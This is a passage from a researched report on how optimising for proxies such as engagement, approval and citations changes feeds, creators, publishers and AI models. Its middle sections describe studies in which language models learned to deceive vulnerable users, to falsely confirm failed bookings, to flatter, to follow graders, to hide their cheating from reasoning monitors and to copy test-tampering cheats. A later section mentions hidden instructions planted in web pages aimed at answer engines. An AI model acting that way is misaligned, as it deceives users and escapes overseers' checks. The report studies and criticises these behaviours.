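| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | – | −0.17 |
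| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking. The ranking therefore appears to have raised this proxy for what users want while choosing political tweets that they wanted less.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten or so tweets each user had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. So stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy if the goal is an informed reader. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected by engagement ranking, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

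### Trials of different feeds

Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users. They tried chronological order, fewer reshared posts and less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

Some later trials did not need the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts lower in users' X feeds for ten days. This narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in this gap. These results suggest that the rule that replaces engagement-based ranking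 matters more than whether the feed uses an algorithm.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which ran for six months from September 2024. A browser extension showed 9,386 American desktop users, assigned at random, either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added stories from 95 news outlets until they made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded the two alternatives that used its classifiers.

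Across the five alternatives, the gap in feelings between the parties fell by about 1.5 points. The study tested ten outcomes chosen in advance, so one could easily pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, but Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, which makes the effect more believable. News knowledge did not improve, even with the feed that added news, and users reported slightly worse experiences overall.

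Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's ranking was meant to maximise time spent on its desktop site, it evidently did not do so. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can become less divisive without necessarily reducing engagement.

### What these trials leave out

All these feed experiments changed what some users saw but left the supply of posts unchanged. Even a trial with thousands of users gives a creator little reason to post differently, because almost everyone in the creator's audience still has the old ranking.

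Suppose an angry headline brings 1,000 views under the old ranking and a calm one brings 800, and a new ranking reverses these numbers. If the platform tests the new ranking on 1 percent of users, the angry headline still brings 998 views and the calm one 802, so a creator who wants views keeps writing angry headlines. If the platform then gives the new ranking to everyone, calm headlines bring 200 more views than angry ones, and creators start to write more of them, which the test could not have shown.

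Stray and colleagues expect the full effect to be larger than the one they measured, because creators would have a reason to write constructive posts. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to write whatever the classifier rates as compassionate, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the other side. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, a ranking rule that works best for a fixed set of items can do worse once creators respond. Facebook's 2018 change reached all its producers, but there was no comparison group.

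A test on viewers can also miss harm to the future supply of content. In 2022 an Asian short-video platform removed half of the videos by small creators from the pool that its recommender used for some randomly chosen viewers. These viewers watched 0.33 percent more, according to Hu, Huang and Zhang's *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*. A platform that looked only at this result might show everyone fewer videos by small creators. But that would reduce those creators' audience, and a second experiment on the same platform found that audience size affects how much they produce.

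### Giving producers more attention

In the second experiment, the platform promoted the videos of randomly chosen creators. Small creators (fewer than 1,000 followers) got 266 percent more exposure than the control group. They made 5.9 percent more videos, with no measured loss of quality.

Two experiments found that giving producers more exposure had small average effects on their activity. Facebook showed posts from a random 2 percent of producers more often in their followers' feeds. These producers received 26 percent more likes but posted only 0.19 percent more, according to *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022). In an experiment with 4.9 million users, Twitter promoted some users' tweets for two weeks. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*,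 estimated that the average user spent 8.4 seconds longer on the platform over the following two weeks for each additional like, reply or other engagement. For the most responsive 1 percent of users, the increase was more than two minutes.

A low average response can therefore hide a few producers who respond strongly. This matters on the open web, where a handful of operators run most of the French-language AI news sites that Manach found. Most participants in these experiments were also ordinary users with little money at stake, so their weak response is a poor guide to how a business that depends on traffic would behave.

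The experiments also can't predict what would happen if a platform promoted everyone. Mummalaneni and colleagues note that raising every tweet's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Recommender Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows a related problem with comparing treated and control creators. If each creator starts with 100 views and promotion moves 20 from each control creator to each treated one, treated creators end up with 120 and control creators with 80. The difference is 40 views, although promotion gave each treated creator only 20 more and added none to the total.

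One solution is to divide users and creators together, so that each group of creators competes only for its own group of users. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes such a test for a system that finds each new item 200 initial viewers. In this kind of test, a new rule can apply to a creator's whole audience, as it would after a full launch. This division is harder to arrange when followers and friends belong to different groups.

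### Changing what earns the reward

Giving producers more attention for the same posts tests whether they respond to the size of a reward. To test whether they change what they make, an experiment has to change which content is rewarded. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week test of a ranking system designed to reward content for niche audiences. Users consumed 0.71 percent more topics. The paper attributes this to creators making more targeted content, but the new ranking could have produced the same result by showing existing items to different people. The number of active creators rose by only 0.17 percent among those with more than 1,000 followers and 0.06 percent among the rest.

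In the clearest test, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025, *Incentivizing Engagement*) randomly assigned writers at a Kenyan news outlet to earn either a fixed amount per article or an amount that depended on clicks. *Media and motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2019), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that paying by views increased views per article by 180 percent and total views by 120 percent. Writers paid by views submitted fewer articles but chose more popular ones.

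These effects are far larger than those of giving users more attention, possibly in part because the writers were earning money and could choose their subjects. The results show that changing what earns pay can quickly change what producers make, but view counts don't measure whether the articles informed readers better. The experiment also followed writers who already worked for one outlet, which could reject their articles. On the open web, anyone who expects to profit from a new payment rule can start a site, and none of these experiments measured how many people would.

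## Language models trained or selected on approval

Companies that build language models usually finish training them with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, people paid to compare answers, or an automated grader such as a set of software tests. These people and programs are the model's supply ecosystem. The model is the optimizer, approval is the proxy, and a task done well is the target.

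Website owners adapt because the buyer pays them. Users earn nothing for a thumbs-up, so they have little reason to game it, and most of the gaming here comes from the model. The model can exploit a weakness in how people or graders judge without changing them. It can also change the people who will rate it later, which is an example of auto-induced distributional shift. There is a lot of evidence that models exploit such weaknesses, but much less that they change the people who rate them.

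### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. Each round of training made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely, and the updated model then held the next round of conversations.

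In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

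Not all real users would reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only a small share of users being vulnerable. Their background notes hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A model can gain approval by treating vulnerable users differently. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 percent approval, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets 100 percent. A company that tracked average approval would see a small improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language would not have revealed the problem either, because in the experiment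 with 2 percent vulnerable users, the trained model scored the same as the original on those tests.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk customers out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

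In most of these settings, users rated by fixed rules, so the model only exploited a measure. In the one exception, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the model raised its score by changing what users did. But the researchers wrote the rule that made the harmful choice pleasant, and they call this setup unrealistic.

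### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, voters and followers. Each model wrote competing versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a post about a news story, under instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then chose the version they preferred.

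El and Zou trained the models to write more like the winning versions. A variant called text feedback also trained the models to predict the reasons the audience gave. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on new material and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
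|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised a death toll of at least 78 to 80. The share of campaign statements with populist language also increased, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama.

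The figures in El and Zou's abstract are less reliable than those in the table. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation. In each of these pairs, the two figures come from different training runs. The third pair, 7.5 percent more engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation, comes from a single run, but the 188.6 percent increase is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Some of the other changes are tiny. If each model wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13.

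Llama's posts won more followers while misleading less often, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But the audience saw only the messages, so it could not punish a false claim about a product or a news story. Customers who received the watch case and found it wasn't silicone might choose differently next time.

El and Zou also showed real people 925 pairs of product descriptions by Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 percent of cases, close to its share among simulated customers. This suggests that the simulated customers approximated real people's first impressions of a sales pitch reasonably well, but El and Zou did not run the same check for elections or social media.

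The simulated audience never changed, so these results also show only that the models exploited a measure. Each model won its extra share from an untrained rival, so the gains would probably shrink if competitors used the same training. Two equally trained sellers would again split the customers evenly, and both would give them more misleading pitches.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward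 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8 (invented numbers). If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8(1-w) + 0.6w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.7(1-w) + 0.8w$$

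Training favours the honest answer as long as $w$ is below one third. With the same users and ratings, it favours honesty by a small margin at $w = 0.3$ and flattery at $w = 0.4$.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, none of which measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the good results from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

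The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on user ratings or a fixed list of questions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch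 even if the A/B results were good.

This case involves real users, but OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed, so the effect of the thumbs-up signal is uncertain. There is no sign that users' standards changed in the few days the update was live. The reversal was much faster than the response to made-for-advertising sites, probably because ChatGPT users see every answer they get. A milder increase in flattery could have gone unnoticed.

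### What flattery does to the people who rate it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flattering answers affect readers' judgment. It first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

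The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do or a less flattering one. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point (25 percent) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

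In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read one AI reply. Flattery had larger effects here, making people feel 43 to 62 percent more in the right and 21 to 28 percent less willing to make amends. The effects were about the same whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI.

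People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. In a preprint with the same title, which covers two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated these replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on these ratings would therefore be training it to make people worse at judging their own conflicts.

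This is direct evidence that a model can degrade the judgment of the people who rate it. The evidence is clearest for the imagined conflicts, because an outside verdict had gone against the readers. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, so those results show only that people became more certain. The experiments also compared flattering replies with critical ones rather than with no advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves.

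Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, although the model flattered them and gave more reasons in favour of those leanings. Greater flattery weakened this effect. The results are compatible on that point with those of Cheng and colleagues, who measured only the effect of flattery, because useful information in the advice can outweigh it.

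Findings conflict on whether users prefer flattery. Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more flattering responses, while Cheng and colleagues' participants rated them higher. People may want support when they describe a quarrel and accuracy when they have a decision to make. If so, the risk from training on user ratings is greatest in conversations about personal problems. Schwardmann also found that leading models were not becoming more flattering over time.

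Neither experiment tested the full feedback loop. To show that flattery changes the ecosystem, researchers would have to find that people who have used a flattering model for months rate honest answers lower than they otherwise would. Who gives ratings could also change, even if nobody changes their mind. If people who enjoy flattery come back more often and those who dislike it leave, the company will collect more ratings from people who enjoy it. Cheng and colleagues measured only how willing people were to return, not whether they did.

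### Models that follow their grader

An automated grader doesn't change its standards after a conversation, but a model can learn to follow the grader instead of the people it is supposed to serve. This is hard to detect because following the grader and doing what the developer wants usually lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

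They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards a behaviour $f$ and another party, such as the developer, wants the opposite. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy does $f$ afterwards, then

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{other party wants } f)$$

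A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

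| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise nearly as often before training on any documents as it did after training on documents in which an invented grader rewards completion, so those documents changed its behaviour little. Documents in which the grader rewards honesty changed it much more. The model then kept its promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leaders asking it to finish the task.

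Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also followed the grader more as training went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, because that should have widened all the gaps.

In a separate comparison, Højmark and colleagues tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests that graded their code. The average gap on one style choice was 86 points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

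The o3 results come from a single training run, and the versions tested were not the model OpenAI released. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. In checks on models the researchers had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but on three of four tests it wrongly found that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

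The grader stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence about the model, not about a changed ecosystem. It suggests that a model's good behaviour in a test may depend on what the grader rewards, much as some made-for-advertising pages hide their ads from visitors who type in the address directly.

Penalties can make such behaviour harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read models' written reasoning and catch cheating on coding tasks. Once the monitor's findings counted towards the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intention.

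### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. Vaid studied what happens when that output includes a cheat, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked).

Each agent was given a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited tampering with tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent might add a line that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled as accepted.

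When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't get the sentence.

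Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid did not control who saw a cheat in that experiment, and some problems may simply have been easier to cheat on. In a later experiment Vaid planted the cheats, which rules out this explanation:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
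|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers, using a different setup, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

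An accepted cheat gives other agents both a working method and a sign that the system tolerates it. Vaid helps to separate the two by changing only the cheat's label. When a line added to the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The label matters, but most agents still used the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated.

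Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat with no label, compared with 82 percent if the record already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove both the reward for the cheat and the misleading label.

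Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, in networks without warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. But on a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat in 3,055 attempts, so how far a cheat spreads can depend heavily on the task.

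The ecosystem in these experiments was artificial, but it did change. The models and the tests stayed fixed, but each cheat altered the record that other agents worked from and made further cheating more likely. This resembles website owners copying a page design that sells, except that the agents earned nothing from being accepted.

The effect was much weaker outside the conversation in which it began. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 percent. Training a later model on the accepted work might make the habit permanent, but Vaid did not test this.

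## Answer engines, music services and AI agents in open markets

Publishers, people who upload music, job applicants and online sellers earn money when an automated system or a busy employer chooses them. Almost anyone can enter these markets, and those who do have a stronger reason than people who rate a chatbot's answers to learn what the chooser responds to. AI has also made it easy for them to act on what they learn.

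### How an answer engine chooses its sources

An answer engine, such as Google's AI Overviews or ChatGPT with web search, replies to a question with a written summary and links to some of the pages behind it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, the survey of techniques for winning such links, divides the process into steps. The engine decides whether to search the web at all, retrieves a set of pages, ranks them, and passes the top few to a language model. The model then writes the answer and cites some of those pages. A page's chance of a citation is therefore a product of three probabilities:

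$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

In one study that the survey covers, ChatGPT skipped the web search in 57.8 percent of runs. Suppose an engine searches 42 percent of the time, retrieves a page in 10 percent of those searches and cites it in half of those cases. It then cites the page in 2.1 percent of its answers. If a rewrite of the page raises the citation rate after retrieval from 50 to 70 percent but lowers the retrieval rate from 10 to 7 percent, the engine still cites the page in about 2.1 percent of answers.

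A page's owner writes the text, and the answer engine evaluates it. The owner's usual reward is a visit or a brand mention. The reader sees the answer but often can't tell whether it is right. Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that models favoured pages that closely matched the question, often over pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references. The proxy here is apparent relevance, which an owner can easily write into a page.

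A high search ranking doesn't guarantee a citation. In an audit that the survey covers, 53 percent of the web domains cited in Google's AI overviews were missing from the first ten ordinary results, and 27 percent were missing from the first hundred. Google describes the overviews' sources as "top web results", according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). After two months, only 18 percent of an overview's cited pages were the same, compared with 45 percent of ordinary results.

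### Writing to be cited

Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice of writing for these engines "generative engine optimization" (GEO). In their experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each question and rewrote one of the five. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, a gain of about 41 percent. The other four pages lost what this one gained, because the five shares always add up to 100 percent. Marketers often present the gain as a general promise, although the experiment covered only pages already supplied to the model.

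Later tests were less encouraging. Puerto and colleagues (2025) tried 54 combinations of technique and subject area, and only three gave a significant improvement. In 252,000 trials, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) found that a page's relevance and its position in the text given to the model had the most influence on whether the model cited it first. Kim and colleagues (2026) included the retrieval step, using 171,003 documents. They found that rewriting the body of a page to attract citations reduced its final citations by about 6 percent, because the rewritten pages did worse at the earlier steps.

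Evidence from live websites is scarce. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied a site that rewrote some of its pages for answer engines. The site's visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it had not rewritten also grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. After adjusting for this growth, they estimated that rewriting multiplied visits by 1.82, but a stricter check against other dates couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.16). The survey concludes that no technique it reviewed has a stable, lasting effect on whether engines find a page or on what readers do next.

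Manipulation can shift recommendations further, at least once the engine has retrieved the page. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) planted text aimed at the model on pages they controlled, which raised the rate at which an engine recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0 to 59.4 percent. The products have changed since then, and the test doesn't show how often an engine would find such a page unaided. The survey would distinguish honest optimization from manipulation by whether the facts stay true, the evidence is real, the text informs readers rather than giving the model hidden commands, and the page discloses its commercial purpose.

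*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a defence in which the engine rates the reliability of each page separately from deciding whether to cite it. The engine normally leaves out a suspicious page unless it can't support the answer without that page. The survey warns that strict filters could penalise small businesses that describe their own products honestly.

Brands have a reason to try GEO despite the weak evidence. When Sharma (2026) asked ChatGPT about the products of 112 startups by name, it recognised 99.4 percent of them but suggested them in only 3.32 percent of general queries. Flynn and Fischer link the growth of AI slop sites to the competition to influence what chatbots recommend.

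Nobody knows whether GEO has made answers worse. Xu and colleagues (2026) judged that about 11 percent of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews lacked sufficient support. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a detector on 19,154 pages that engines had cited, and it labelled about 16 percent as AI-generated. Neither figure has an earlier baseline or separates optimised pages from the rest. The models in which publishers compete to appear in AI answers predict wasteful rewriting, but nobody has measured a resulting decline in answer quality.

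### Fewer visits for the sites behind the answers

The loss of visits to publishers is much better documented. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in early 2026 in which 1,065 Americans used a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space.

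On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. Overviews cut these clicks by 38 percent, which Agarwal and Sen put at 39.8 percent in a later article. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often. Overviews did not change how much people searched, and people who saw them did not rate their search experience any higher.

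Observational data support the same conclusion. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed a representative panel of 900 US adults through March 2025. Panel members clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview, and on a source cited in the overview in 1 percent of those visits. On pages without an overview, they clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits. The researchers collected the result pages in April, so they may have misclassified some searches, but random errors of this kind would tend to hide a difference between the two groups rather than create one.

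Overviews probably explain only part of publishers' overall loss. They appeared on about 42 percent of searches in the experiment. If the other searches also brought about 0.61 clicks each, overviews reduced total clicks by 0.42 × 38 percent, or about 16 percent. Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 percent between July 2025 and July 2026, according to data from the traffic-measurement firm Chartbeat that Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, and Google was already showing overviews at the start of that period.

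Publishers may also depend on the kinds of search that most often trigger AI overviews, and some readers have moved to chatbots. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of the decline in traffic. Visits from people who go directly to a publisher or search for its name have also been falling, partly because audiences have changed their habits.

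Over two years, search referrals fell 60 percent for small publishers, 47 percent for medium-sized ones and 22 percent for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Ziff Davis, a large company that owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, said its Google referrals fell about 37 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after a fall of about 23 percent a year earlier. Together, these falls removed about half of its referrals. Its content appeared in Google's AI answers about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times the clicks it received from Google Search, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an appearance takes no effort from the reader.

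The revenue figures fit the traffic figures quite well. According to PPC Land's *Ziff Davis writes off $54.8m on health media*, Ziff Davis said in August 2025 that ads on its own web traffic brought in roughly 35 percent of revenue, about 40 percent of it from search. Search visits therefore supported about 14 percent of revenue. Losing 37 percent of that would cost about $16 million a quarter, and Ziff Davis's advertising and performance-marketing revenue fell by about $15.5 million. Other things also changed that year, so the match may be partly luck.

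Attribution can credit publishers with too few sales as well as too many. Affiliate publishers recommend products and earn a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. *Affiliate publishers are trying to put a price on AI influence* (Owen, 2026) describes how their recommendations can now influence a purchase through an AI answer without that click. The publisher can then lose credit for a sale it helped cause.

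The damage to content is still mostly a prediction, although the lost visits that would cause it have been measured. Ziff Davis plans to cut its headcount by 10 percent, and USA TODAY Co. has announced $100 million in annual savings. Fewer staff could mean less original reporting, as in Peyronnet's model. But AI also writes most of Ziff Davis's new software code, so some of its cuts may be unrelated to search. Neither company's figures measure the quality of what it publishes.

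### Publishers that buy visitors back

The hundred largest media publishers spent an estimated $113 million on search ads in July 2026, 41 percent more than a year earlier, and received 23.7 million visits. *Publishers spent $113m in one month buying back their search traffic* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from an Adweek report based on Similarweb's tracking data. Free visits to the same publishers have been falling, by 26.7 percent in a year at Forbes and 28.9 percent at CNN.

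This spending probably doesn't push ordinary publishers towards the made-for-advertising business, which also depends on bought visitors. The visits bought with this spending cost an average of about $4.77 each, almost a hundred times as much as the 5-cent clicks in the slideshow example. At a CPM of $1.50, a publisher would have to show each visitor about 3,200 ads to earn the money back.

Scott Messer, a media consultant, says that publishers are buying visitors on lucrative shopping searches, where the tactic pays for itself. If a bank pays a $100 commission for each new credit-card customer, a publisher that pays $4.77 a visit breaks even when one visitor in 21 takes out a card.

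This is still arbitrage. As in the AdSense arbitrage of 2007, the advertiser, here a bank, might have reached the same person with its own search ad. The publisher is useful if its comparison helps the reader choose a better card, but it also has an incentive to list the cards with the highest commissions first.

So far, a few companies account for most of this spending. Forbes spent $72.2 million of the July total and accounted for about three quarters of the growth over three years. It also ran the slideshow subdomain that Adalytics investigated. The New York Times spent $11.3 million, but it sells subscriptions and can wait longer to earn its money back. The other 98 publishers spent an average of about $300,000 each. Comparing the pages that paid and unpaid visitors land on would show whether buying visitors has changed what these publishers produce, but no such comparison seems to exist.

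Ordinary publishers show other signs of pressure. USA TODAY Co.'s indirect digital advertising revenue, which comes from ad auctions and recommended links, fell 32 percent. The company blamed fewer search referrals, the loss of a partner, and Google's new policy against back-button hijacking, in which a page interferes with the browser's back button to keep a visitor from leaving. The last explanation implies that the company or its partners had been making money from this practice.

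### Google's reply, opt-outs and licences

Google disputes the publishers' account. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that total click volume is "relatively stable", and another executive, Nick Fox, told the BBC that "the web is thriving". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, also notes that a US judge dismissed antitrust claims that the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media brought over the overviews.

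Total clicks could stay level while news publishers lose clicks, if clicks shift to other kinds of sites or people search more. The experiment found no increase in searches, although two weeks may be too short for people to form new habits. Google has also claimed that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested this and found no difference in how long visitors stayed or how often they left immediately.

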